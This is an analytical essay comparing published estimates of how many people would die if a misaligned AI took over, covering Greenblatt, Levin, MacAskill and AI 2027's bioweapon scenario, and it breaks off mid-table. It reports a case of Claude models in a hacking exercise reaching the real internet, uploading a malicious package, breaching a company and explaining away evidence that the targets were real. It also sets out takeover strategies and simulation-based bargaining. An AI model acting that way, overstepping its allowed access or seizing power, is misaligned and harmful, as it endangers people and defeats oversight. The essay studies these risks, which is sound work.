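Another participant thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect an advanced mind to give up a fixed share of its resources no matter how much that share could buy. People often respond to problems without much regard for their size, but a superintelligence that reasoned this way in general would be much less capable. Greenblatt replied that it isn't obvious that advanced minds would care only about the total amount of what they want. It's also unclear which ability such an AI would lack, since it could count galaxies accurately and still refuse to kill people for one. But this shows only that such an AI is possible, and Greenblatt's estimate depends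 on such AIs being fairly common.

Another commenter roughly calculated how much computation an AI would give up by keeping people alive. If a comfortable human life takes up 100 times the person's weight in matter, and an AI could turn that matter into the best computer physics seems to allow, it would forgo about 10³⁹ operations for each second one person lived. All of today's computers would need some three billion years to do that many. The commenter thought this ruled out survival for people who weren't uploads. A reader replied that, if the argument was sound, they themselves should prefer a universe without biological humans.

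Even an AI that sets aside shares of its resources for different causes might not keep humans alive. It might have a vast number of other causes that each deserve a tiny share, and slowing down for humans would lose it galaxies it could have used for those causes. It might value whales and chimpanzees as much as people, and protecting everything it cared about would take far more resources than sheltering humans. Or it might have a weak wish to make Earth more beautiful or fill it with some other form of life, and acting on that wish could kill everyone. Greenblatt accepted the point about animals, though he expected an AI to care more about what humans want. He thought an AI with other plans for Earth could still keep people alive with few resources.

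### Payment for keeping people alive

Aliens that an AI met later might compensate it for having kept humans alive. Compensation might also come through acausal trade, for example from humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse who had solved alignment. Greenblatt concedes that nearly everyone able to compensate the AI might have better uses for their resources. But keeping humans alive takes so few resources that a tiny fraction of them would be enough, and he thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about such things. The AI would also have to be interested in compensation, which he doesn't take for granted.

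Matolcsi gives the fullest version of the simulation argument that Christiano used. Humans who had solved alignment and settled much of the universe would simulate many civilisations that are about to build AI. If a simulated AI leaves people alone and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it can expect at most a server to run on.

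Let *q* be the probability that an AI which has just taken over assigns to being in such a simulation. By sparing people it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't, so for an AI that wants as many planets as possible, sparing them is worthwhile if

10*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/11 ≈ 9%

Matolcsi expects *q* to be much higher than that, because the simulated civilisations would outnumber the real ones. The AI would have to give up more than one planet, since it would also have to delay its expansion. But even if rival aliens were expanding towards Earth, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, and thinks future people would be willing to give up more than that.

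The scheme would be better at preventing extinction than at preventing mass killing. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's ten planets in proportion to how many people it killed, but would still give it two if it left some human population permanently alive and free. An AI racing to take over would accept losing a few planets if using nuclear weapons improved its chances of winning a universe. After it had won, though, it would have little reason to kill the survivors.

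Soares doubts that anyone could afford to pay. He distinguishes a 20% chance that humanity succeeds from success in 20% of the branches that start from today, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed. If success now required 75 quantum coin flips to go the right way, one branch in 2⁷⁵ would survive. Ord's figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies, or 1.5 × 10²¹ stars. The survivors could then offer

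1.5 × 10²¹ / 2⁷⁵ ≈ 0.04 stars

for each branch that failed, even if they gave up everything they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe that humanity's chances are anywhere near that low. He adds that the payers needn't share humanity's history up to the present day, so histories that diverged 200 years ago would count too.

Soares also thinks that the survivors might not want to give up the resources, because a civilisation could get more value from one large universe than from two small ones. Matolcsi replied that a small minority could provide everything the scheme needs. He added that if this was Soares's real objection, Soares should tell people that humanity could make their children much safer by promising a billionth of its future resources, but that Soares would rather keep those resources for something more fun.

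Wei Dai, a commenter, pointed out that people today cannot make their descendants keep the promise, since the descendants will already be safe and will gain nothing by keeping it. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult who had become rich probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of the money on action figures. That reply is fair if the descendants are sentimental in the way people are now, but Dai expected them to think they owed their former selves nothing.

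Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, raised a harder objection. An AI that won could run simulations too, to convince its younger self that it was probably free to do as it liked. If humans had only a small chance of winning, the AI would have far more resources for this than they would. Bushnaq expected the same result as in ordinary bargaining, where humanity gets a share roughly proportional to its chance of winning. He didn't know whether this would keep people alive for an hour, a year or a billion years. A third commenter agreed that the simulations were a distraction, but thought ordinary acausal trade could probably still get humanity a planet in the worlds where it loses.

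### What the buyers would want

Even generous buyers might not want what humans want. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought trade was much less than 50% likely to save people from something like death, and would have said less than 1% if not for the possibility that they had misunderstood the problem.

When the AI has to decide, it won't know which aliens exist or what they will pay for. Scanning everyone and storing the copies would let it sell to most of them. Buyers who care about people can have them revived, and buyers who are only curious may prefer a perfect record to people whose ancestors have lived in a shelter for millions of years. The AI would lose only the buyers who insist that the original people stay alive. The commenter suspected that aliens would respect human wishes roughly as much as humans respect the wishes of trees.

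Greenblatt said it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that most humans regard as about as bad as death. He expected much of the demand to come from beings who wanted to satisfy people's preferences, and most people would prefer not to be scanned and put into storage. If he is right, trade supports his 25% estimate. If the commenter is right, whether trade prevents extinction depends on Greenblatt's test of consent for uploads and on whether anyone ever runs the copies.

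### A reader who expects almost no caring

The reader who proposed the points for people and stars put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader gave 1% to values from training, 1% to trade with human survivors in other branches, and 5 to 10% to aliens, for a total of 7 to 12%.

Training gets only 1% because the reader thinks concern for people would survive superintelligence only if alignment went very well, in which case the AI wouldn't have taken over. This is a good reason to expect less kindness from AIs that take over than from AIs in general. But it is a much stronger reason to doubt that they would care a lot about people than to doubt that they would care slightly, because an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on people still has almost as much to gain from a takeover as one that would spend nothing.

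The chance of extinction is 86 to 91% if the AI has a 10 to 15% chance of having a motive to spare people and the rest of Greenblatt's calculation stays the same. This assumes that everyone dies in the expansion if the AI has no such motive, and that somebody survives it if the AI does.

### How his figures have moved

Greenblatt made a rougher estimate in 2023, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. When someone asked why he was so pessimistic, given how many reasons he saw for an AI to spare people, he said the 50% felt more like a third that day. He later lowered the figures further in an undated edit to the comment.

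| Estimate | More than half die | More than 99% die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment, 2023 | Not given | 50% | 0.50 × 2/3 ≈ 33% |
| Reply in the same thread | Not given | About 33% | About 22%, if two-thirds still applies |
| Undated edit | 40% | 20% | About 13%, if two-thirds still applies |
| *Notes*, September 2025 | Not given | Not given | 25% |
| Later comment on *Notes* | 35% from expansion alone | Not given | 25% or about 32% |

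His definitions also changed a little. In 2023 he didn't count it as killing if an AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then let civilisation end, but his 2025 definition would count that as extinction.

The last row reflects the exchange about stored copies, after which Greenblatt said he was a bit less optimistic. He raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, from about 25% to 35%. He also gave "maybe 25%" for something that is effectively extinction, but didn't make clear whether this covered expansion alone or every cause. If he meant every cause, his original estimate hasn't changed. If he meant expansion alone, the 25% replaces his earlier 15%, and the total becomes 1 − 0.75 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 32%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

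## Levin: either few people die or nearly everyone does

About half of the deaths that Greenblatt expects after a takeover happen in futures where some people survive. John Clark Levin considers such futures unlikely. He wrote down his disagreements when Greenblatt's notes came out and posted them on LessWrong in 2026, with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity | 29% |
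| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

Outcomes in the bottom row could still involve many deaths, since 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. Levin thinks a takeover would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone, with very little probability in between. His expected death toll given takeover is around 89% of humanity, well above Greenblatt's 50%.

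### Where the 89% comes from

If all three rows described takeovers, the average would be much lower. Assume that half of humanity dies on average in the middle row and nobody in the bottom one:

0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50% = 33%

Levin doesn't show how he gets to 89%, but leaving out the bottom row and rescaling the other two produces the same figure:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

If this reconstruction is right, Levin counts every future with few deaths as one without a takeover. That fits his description of those futures, in which humans have constrained the superintelligence or aligned it well enough that it does little harm. Then 78% of takeovers (0.29/0.37) would end in extinction or a tiny captive remnant.

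The calculation leaves no room for an AI that seizes all power and lets nearly everyone live. Suppose that 13 of the 63 percentage points are bloodless takeovers of this kind. The chance of takeover rises from 37% to 50%, and expected fatalities fall to

0.33 / 0.50 = 66%

The chance of extinction or captivity falls from 78% to 58%. Levin would only have to change which futures he calls takeovers, not how many people he thinks die in them. Relabelling can't close the whole gap with Greenblatt, though. Even if every future in the table were a takeover, which Levin clearly doesn't think, extinction or captivity would still have a 29% chance, compared with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction.

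The reconstruction also makes the two peaks less surprising. The lower one would consist of futures where AI never takes over, which Greenblatt's estimate doesn't cover. Given a takeover, Levin would have one large peak at the top and a 22% chance of something in between.

Levin says his 89% is arithmetically closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view but geometrically closer to Greenblatt's. He is probably comparing ratios of something like the share of people who survive. That share is 11% on his figure and 50% on Greenblatt's, a factor of about 4.5. If Yudkowsky and Soares expect 1% to survive (they haven't given a number), Levin differs from them by a factor of 11. He agrees with Greenblatt that none of this should affect what most people do about AI.

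### Resistance and sudden collapse

Levin doubts that people would die passively while an AI built factories around them. For that to happen, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly, and it would need an oddly exact amount of concern for people. It would have to care enough to take power without killing them, even though that would probably be harder, but too little to mind killing billions by accident afterwards. He thinks people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately. Either they would beat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

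This assumes that a bloodless takeover is harder for the AI than a violent one. If it is easier, an AI with no concern for people might take over peacefully and kill them later through industrial expansion. Resistance that comes too late also needn't end in extermination, because by the time the oceans were warming, the AI might be strong enough to confine people with little effort, as Shulman argued against Soares. People could also suffer terrible losses in a fight that they won. Greenblatt notes that failed attempts on the way to a takeover could kill many people, which would put the death toll between Levin's peaks.

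Levin also expects human defences to fail all at once. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep most patients alive until there are too many to treat, and then deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then the enemy can massacre them. Levin thinks armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains would similarly hold off a hostile superintelligence until engineered pandemics or self-assembling robots overwhelmed them.

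That is a good reason to expect the death toll to jump from small to enormous, but a weaker reason to expect it to reach 100%. What happens to defenceless people depends on what the winner wants. Germany and Japan were at the mercy of the Allies in 1945, and the Allies occupied them instead of exterminating their people. Levin explicitly describes a *hostile* superintelligence, but one that only wanted power might stop killing people once it was in power.

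### The airliner comparison

Levin compares AI takeovers to airliner accidents. He says most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that is just violent enough. Similarly, he thinks few combinations of an AI's capabilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

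His description of the accidents is roughly right. NTSB's *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001), a report by the US agency that investigates air crashes, covers 568 airline accidents from 1983 to 2000. The right-hand column below includes only those with a fire, at least one serious injury or death, and substantial damage to the aircraft:

| Share of people on board who survived | All accidents | Serious accidents with fire |
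|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 34 | 9 |
| 21–40% | 1 | 1 |
| 41–60% | 2 | 1 |
| 61–80% | 3 | 3 |
| 81–100% | 528 | 12 |

Only 71 of the 568 accidents killed anyone on board. Of those, 34 killed roughly four-fifths or more of the occupants, 31 killed fewer than a fifth, and six fell in between.

But in most of the 568 accidents nobody's life was in danger, and including them makes the middle look smaller than it is. The middle contains about 1% of all the accidents but 19% of the serious ones (5 of 26). A takeover is presumably more like a serious accident, such as a crash with a fire, than a minor one, such as a damaged wingtip.

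Even the worst crashes often left somebody alive. Six of the nine serious accidents in the top row killed everyone, but one person out of 71 survived at Reno in 1985, one out of 155 at Romulus in 1987, and 29 out of 163 at Dallas/Fort Worth in 1985. For humanity, a survival rate of 1% would mean 80 million survivors rather than extinction.

The pattern in plane crashes also has a physical cause that doesn't carry over to an AI takeover. Everyone on a plane hits the ground at the same moment with roughly the same force, whereas people on Earth live in different climates and on different continents, and some grow their own food. But unlike a crash, an AI could later kill the survivors. Levin's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that aims to kill everyone than for one that kills people while doing something else.

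Levin has a separate argument about accidental deaths. Electronics can work in many climates that would kill people, so an AI that remade Earth for its own convenience would probably kill well over half of humanity. That seems right, unless the AI moves people into shelters first. His example of nuclear weapons is less persuasive. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, people could destroy city centres tens of thousands of times over, and he infers that a superintelligence might be able to kill humanity many times over. But people have used only two nuclear weapons in war, so it's hard to infer a death toll from the ability to kill.

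### AIs that act irrationally

Much of the case for survival depends on an AI weighing the galaxies it would lose through delay against its slight concern for people. Levin expects that some rogue AIs won't reason this way. When AIs defy humans today, he says, it's usually because they have slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment overturns its picture of reality and jolts it into killing everyone, even if it has to sacrifice a lot and take great risks to do so.

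In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that allow a partial test of this. Its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account with the main public repository of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran it from points partway through the incident, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence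 was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the task's history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had been more willing to take the models' stated beliefs at face value. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it kept attacking in most reruns.

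Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. The models were irrational, as Levin would predict, but they were reckless about finishing a job rather than psychotic or malicious. A far more capable AI with the same fault could cause mass death by continuing its task and explaining away the evidence that people were dying. It would have no particular reason to hunt down the survivors, so these findings are better evidence for accidental killing than for Levin's deliberately omnicidal AI. However, the models had instructions to attack something in these exercises, and nobody knows whether the fault would persist in a superintelligence.

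The incidents are also some evidence against Matolcsi's hope that an AI which suspects it is in a simulation will spare people to earn a reward. Mythos 5 treated the same suspicion as permission to go ahead. Nobody had offered it a reward for restraint, so the cases aren't equivalent, but believing that nothing is real can evidently make an AI less careful.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a different sort of irrationality. They usually gave models each question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

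error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and includes a lot of variance if its answers are scattered. On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were sometimes more erratic on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AIs to cause something like industrial accidents, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

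This supports Levin's premise but weakens his conclusion. Killing every human would be a very long task, because it would mean finding people in bunkers, on ships and in remote valleys. An AI that failed erratically might kill a great many people and then do something else, which would belong in Levin's 8%. But an AI that had taken over the world would presumably be more coherent than average. The experiments also used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are now far behind the best, and combining several attempts made the errors less erratic.

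### Would seizing power require killing?

Greenblatt gives fairly low figures for the takeover itself (a quarter of people killed on average, a 5% chance of extinction), partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) collected data on 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half involved any deaths. Greenblatt thinks avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy, and that the same could be true for an AI.

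Several people who commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought the comparison with coups was weak, because coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI doesn't. Greenblatt answered that rulers of countries whose wealth is mostly minerals need very few of their citizens. One critic replied that even those rulers avoid mass murder because other countries would stop buying the minerals. That wouldn't deter an AI that meant to take over the whole world, because it would have no foreign buyers to lose.

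The critics are right that those two restraints disappear. But plotters also avoid killing because it makes people resist, and an AI that hadn't yet won would have the same reason to avoid it. It might also need human workers and allies for a while. De Bruin found that coups against military regimes are less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships. Military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed, and they tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to keep it. By analogy, an AI takeover should be most violent when the contest is close and people expect to die if they lose. A superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage could avoid much of that violence, particularly if people believed it would let them live.

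Greenblatt's main example is AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025. In the version where companies and governments keep racing, an American AI called Agent-5 considers an open coup but decides against it because humans could still switch it off. Instead it gains influence as an excellent adviser and lobbyist, and by the end of 2027 humans have probably lost their last chance of control. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese rival persuade their governments to agree to a treaty that replaces both AIs with a jointly designed successor. The treaty is supposed to serve both countries, but it is really a bargain between the two AIs.

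The successor waits until mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories and solar panels. It then infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, in case the AI wants to study or revive them.

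The AIs control the world for about two and a half years before killing people on a large scale. Greenblatt points out that the killing hardly affects their chances of taking over, and that killing people earlier would only have increased the risk of a strong response. He would count these as deaths from industrial expansion after an almost bloodless takeover. Levin's prediction that nearly everyone dies also comes true, but without the desperate resistance he expects. The AIs have captured governments and the media, and most people are living comfortably on a basic income.

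The story can't settle whether people would survive, because it assumes the AIs have almost no concern for human preferences. Greenblatt thinks these AIs would probably have been capable of acausal trade well before they killed anyone. If so, they might have had a reason to spare people that the story leaves out.

### AIs that can't afford to wait

An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would be more vulnerable than a far more capable one. One commenter on the notes expected it to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. The commenter thought this was by far the most plausible route to extinction. Greenblatt wasn't convinced, and asked how much an AI would improve its chances by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. The question matters because an AI might need to remove an army or a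 government without needing to kill farmers on another continent.

Watching people would be an alternative to killing them, but a weak AI might not have the computing power. In an older discussion, one participant imagined a system that could process 10¹⁶ tokens, or fragments of words, in six months. If it divided them equally among eight billion people, it would have

10¹⁶ / (8 × 10⁹ people × 259,200 minutes) ≈ 5 tokens per person per minute

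That's only a few words, but the AI could concentrate on the most dangerous tenth of the population, which would give it about 50 tokens a minute for each of them. Another participant pointed out that an AI that cared about people only 0.1% as much as its other goals would need to be about 99.9% sure that they weren't a threat, or killing them could look like the safer choice.

Nuclear war might be a quicker way to weaken humanity. Another commenter on the notes suggested that an AI with just enough robots, power and factories to rebuild afterwards could start one by hacking weapons systems or faking launch orders. The commenter therefore expected the takeover to be much deadlier than Greenblatt did. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a billion people directly and less than 25% of humanity in total. He saw no strong argument that nuclear winter, in which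 soot blocks sunlight and crops fail, would kill far more. The commenter accepted that their information was out of date, and added that whoever controlled advanced AI could reduce the famine if they chose to.

Greenblatt guesses that nuclear war could still kill up to two billion people but would leave most of humanity alive. Levin considers that kind of outcome rare. It would lead to extinction only if the AI killed the survivors afterwards or other weapons could kill them, and the commenter agreed that this depended largely on whether the AI wanted people to survive.

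Rival AIs would make such gambles more attractive. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over if it strikes now and a 90% chance if it waits a year. Without rivals, it should wait. But if there is more than about a 44% chance that a rival takes over first, waiting cuts its chance to below 50% (0.90 × 0.56), so it should strike now. The commenter who raised nuclear war added that AIs that faithfully obeyed competing humans would face the same pressure.

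Greenblatt gives a simpler reason why the number of AIs matters. Even if most rogue AIs would gain nothing from mass killing, one might be in a position to gain from it. If each of ten AIs independently had a 5% chance of being in that position, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The commenter who expected a virus doubted that the number of AIs mattered much compared with the leading AI's power. Rivals could also bargain instead of fighting, as the two AIs do in AI 2027, although their bargain only postpones the deaths.

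## MacAskill: the human species probably survives

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of the effective altruism movement, wrote on 26 May 2026 that if AI disempowers humanity, there is a better than 50% chance that the human species survives past 2100. He added, "Maybe I'm at 80% or more on this." This implies that the chance of extinction by then is below 50%, and perhaps 20% or less.

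In the post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), Michelle Hutchinson observed that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, worried less about extinction than they did a decade ago and more about small groups of humans seizing power. She gave a common reason for considering misaligned AI the most likely cause of extinction: humanity is resilient even to disasters that kill the vast majority of people, but an AI that found people in its way might wipe them out on purpose. MacAskill replied in a comment the next day that in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, the species continues.

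MacAskill also gave a much lower number in that first reply. He estimated a less than 1% chance that something would happen by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. An AI that killed every human and then colonised the galaxy wouldn't count, because the AI would have come from Earth, so we can learn almost nothing about human survival from this figure.

MacAskill has separately estimated the overall existential risk from AI. In a comment about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he said he had given a range of 1 to 10%, depending on exactly what one means by the term.

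### What the 80% covers

MacAskill's figure is conditional on disempowerment, which includes the peaceful handovers that Greenblatt leaves out. MacAskill thinks that in most such futures "the humans in general feel pretty fine with it". Few people presumably die in these futures, so including them raises the survival rate but gives no evidence about what a hostile AI would do.

The effect could be large. Suppose the species survives in every future that people feel fine about, and in exactly 80% of disempowerment futures overall. All the extinctions then fall among the remaining futures:

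| Share of disempowerment futures that people feel fine about | Chance of extinction in the others |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 / 1.00 = 20% |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.50 = 40% |
| 60% | 0.20 / 0.40 = 50% |
| 80% | 0.20 / 0.20 = 100% |

Since MacAskill says "most", his view falls somewhere below the second row, so his 80% is compatible with hostile takeovers killing everyone half the time, or even every time. His more cautious figure of over 50% would follow from the word "most" alone.

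He says his main argument holds even without the futures that people feel fine about, so he presumably expects people to survive many hostile takeovers too. But he gives no separate number for those. If 60% of the futures are the kind people feel fine about, and the species survives half of the others, the total is

0.60 × 100% + 0.40 × 50% = 80%

That would fit both of his figures, though he may have had something quite different in mind.

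People could also feel fine about an AI that later kills them. In AI 2027, most people are living comfortably under AI rule when the AI releases biological weapons. If many futures in which people feel fine about the AI end that way, the table overstates how deadly the other futures must be.

The 2100 cutoff also makes survival more likely. If an AI took over in 2095, the species would only have to last about five more years. If it took over in 2040 and prevented all further births, some people born in 2039 would still be alive at 61 in 2100. That would count as survival under MacAskill's wording but as extinction under Greenblatt's 300-year limit.

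### One part in ten trillion

Niel Bowerman, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, asked MacAskill to say more about why the species would continue. MacAskill began by estimating that all of current civilisation needs one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and said a tiny fraction of that amount would sustain the species.

The first number is easy to check for energy. Civilisation uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts:

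(2 × 10¹³) / (4 × 10²⁶) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

That is one part in 20 trillion, so MacAskill's figure is about right and slightly overstates what people use. But the figure leaves out the sunlight that grows crops and keeps the planet warm. Letting Earth keep all its sunlight would take one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, or about 9,000 times as much.

Sustaining only the species would take far less energy. At today's average of 2,500 watts per person, 10,000 people would need 25 megawatts, about what two large offshore wind turbines produce at full power. That is one part in 16 billion billion of the Sun's output. But an AI that sustained only 10,000 people would let all but one in every 800,000 die.

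The comparison with the Sun also holds only once the AI has harnessed the Sun's output. Just after a takeover, the AI would have roughly the power stations that exist now, and people would be using nearly everything those stations produce. If the AI's power supply then kept doubling, today's human consumption would fall below 1% of it after seven doublings and below a millionth after twenty. Reaching the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings. Supporting people would therefore take the largest share of the AI's power early on, when the AI might also still be fighting for control.

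Christiano thought that even later, an AI would probably lose more by building slowly enough to keep Earth liveable than by giving up energy. He estimated the loss from building slowly at between a billionth and a trillionth of what the AI could eventually get.

### Does the argument work for a hostile takeover?

MacAskill then argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need to kill everybody to gain power, and that deliberately doing so would be wasteful. This is more plausible if people don't mind losing control and so don't resist. If they did resist, killing some of them could help the AI. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that an AI with only partial power might improve its odds of keeping it by killing most people.

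Still, the AI would gain less and less from further killing. By the time it reached the last fishing villages, it would be using drones and attention on people who couldn't threaten it. So even setting aside the peaceful futures, MacAskill has a good argument that deliberate killing would usually stop short of extinction, but the same argument is much weaker as a reason to think most people would live.

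The argument also doesn't cover accidental killing through industrial expansion, where survival depends on whether some AI has a motive to prevent it.

Greenblatt excludes peaceful handovers to AI and still gives humanity a 75% chance of avoiding extinction, so MacAskill's "over 50%" doesn't depend on them. To defend 80% or more for hostile takeovers alone, MacAskill would have to be slightly more optimistic than Greenblatt, who already thinks an AI is 85% likely to have at least a small motive to spare humans.

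### Would a few caring AIs be enough?

According to MacAskill, people would survive if "a tiny fraction of AIs care a tiny amount" about keeping some humans around. This is a weaker requirement than asking a single ruling AI to care. Suppose there are 100 powerful AIs, each with an independent 2% chance of caring. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

But AIs trained by the same company on much the same data wouldn't be independent. If all 100 were copies of one model, the chance would drop back to 2%.

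As Greenblatt noted, though, having many AIs also makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous. With the same 2% chance for each AI, the chance that at least one is dangerous would also be 87%. The AIs that cared about people would have to stop the dangerous one, and destroying a habitat is usually easier than defending one. They might manage this without fighting, because powerful AIs would all have reason to agree on rules against new and dangerous rivals, and those that cared about people could ask for human safety as one of the terms. But they would need enough power to be included in the negotiations, and people would have to survive until there was an agreement.

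Here is how far a tiny amount of caring might go. Suppose the AIs that care hold 1% of all resources and would give up a billionth of what they have. Together they could offer

0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹

of the total. That would cover civilisation's present energy use 200 times over. If they also had to compensate the other AIs for building more slowly, the bill on Christiano's figures would be somewhere between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹. At the low end they could pay it ten times over, but at the high end they would have only a hundredth of what they needed.

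AIs that wanted to save humans could settle for saving fewer of them. A sealed habitat for 10,000 people wouldn't require anyone else to slow down, provided the other AIs left it alone. Père David's deer survived in a similar way. It died out in China around 1900, but an English duke kept a herd on his estate. The habitat could be less secure than the estate, though, because other AIs might want to take it apart for materials.

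Yudkowsky and Soares reject an earlier step in the argument. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page on their book's website, they write that a thousand AIs with slightly different strange goals would not help humanity. They say that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might negotiate a tenth of the universe for people, but they think developers are nowhere near managing even that.

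However, they set a higher bar than MacAskill does. They ask what it would take for a world of AIs to permanently harbour happy, healthy, free people, and argue that an AI would have to care in just the right way. MacAskill's claim requires only that some humans be alive in 2101, and almost any motive an AI had for keeping them alive would be enough.

### Promises and experiments

Several of the motives MacAskill lists would protect only a small group of people. An AI might care about people for their own sake, or be nostalgic about them. It might want to honour promises it made to win some humans over, or need human subjects for scientific experiments. He also mentions trade with human-like creatures elsewhere and the possibility that humans are simulating the AI. Greenblatt's estimate already relies heavily on these last two reasons.

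An AI's promises could be enough to save the species. An AI that needed help might guarantee the safety of 10,000 engineers, soldiers and their relatives, then keep its word and let everyone else die. Once it had won, none of those people could make it keep its promise, although it might worry that other AIs would stop dealing with it if it didn't. And if it had gained most of its power through bargains that it largely kept, Greenblatt wouldn't call the result a takeover, so this motive for sparing people lowers his estimate less than MacAskill's.

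An AI might also keep people alive to experiment on them. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could learn about the world and test hypotheses without feeling anything like curiosity. That doesn't fully answer MacAskill, because an AI without curiosity might still need the data. But it could perhaps get the same data from stored brain scans, and it would have no use for its subjects once it had learned enough. The 2100 horizon helps MacAskill, since the experiments would only need to last until then.

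### The replies in the thread

Tristan Katz, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, asked MacAskill whether by "most worlds" he meant the most likely ones. Katz could imagine worlds in which humans survived disempowerment, but thought there were "quite compelling arguments" that extinction was the most likely outcome. His question was fair, because survival can be unlikely even if there are many ways it could happen. MacAskill's later figures make clear that he meant probability. Katz didn't give the arguments for extinction in his reply, so it's unclear from the exchange which of MacAskill's steps he would reject.

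A commenter called Linch mostly agreed with MacAskill but expected the death toll to be either very low or very high. Linch linked to Greenblatt's notes and wrote that, having thought through the mechanics of a takeover, they found a death rate near 35% implausible and rates under 5% or over 95% more plausible, even in very violent takeovers.

Levin says something similar, though he puts 8% on the whole range between 1% and 99% of humanity being killed, and Linch gives no probabilities. Neither gives reasons to dismiss every intermediate case. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, which falls well inside that range unless the AI went on killing afterwards.

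The disagreement with Greenblatt may also be smaller than it looks. His 35% is an average across the futures in which humanity survives, and extreme outcomes can produce an average in the middle. If 98% of people died in 34% of those futures and 2% died in the rest, the average would be

0.34 × 98% + 0.66 × 2% ≈ 35%

Combined with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction, that would make a toll above 95% about as likely as not:

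0.25 + 0.75 × 0.34 ≈ 51%

In half of those very deadly takeovers, some people would survive. If 98% of humanity died, 160 million people would be left, and MacAskill would be right that the human species survives.

His estimate is therefore a poor guide to any one person's chances of survival. If the species has an 80% chance of surviving and everyone is killed in the other 20% of futures, expected fatalities could be anywhere from 20%, if nobody dies in the futures where humanity continues, to almost 100%, if only one small colony survives in each of them. MacAskill clearly doesn't expect such small colonies, since he thinks most people would feel fine about most of these futures, but his argument about tiny resources and tiny motives doesn't rule them out.

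### Wildeford's forecast for 2100

Three years earlier, a professional forecaster had given an even lower chance of extinction under a rogue AI. Wildeford (2023), in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, divided the possible states of the world at the end of 2100 into seven. Peter Wildeford was then co-CEO of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and he posted the forecast on 25 July 2023:

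| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like 2023, in the sense that 2023 was broadly like 1946 | 73% |
| A misaligned rogue AI rules | 9% |
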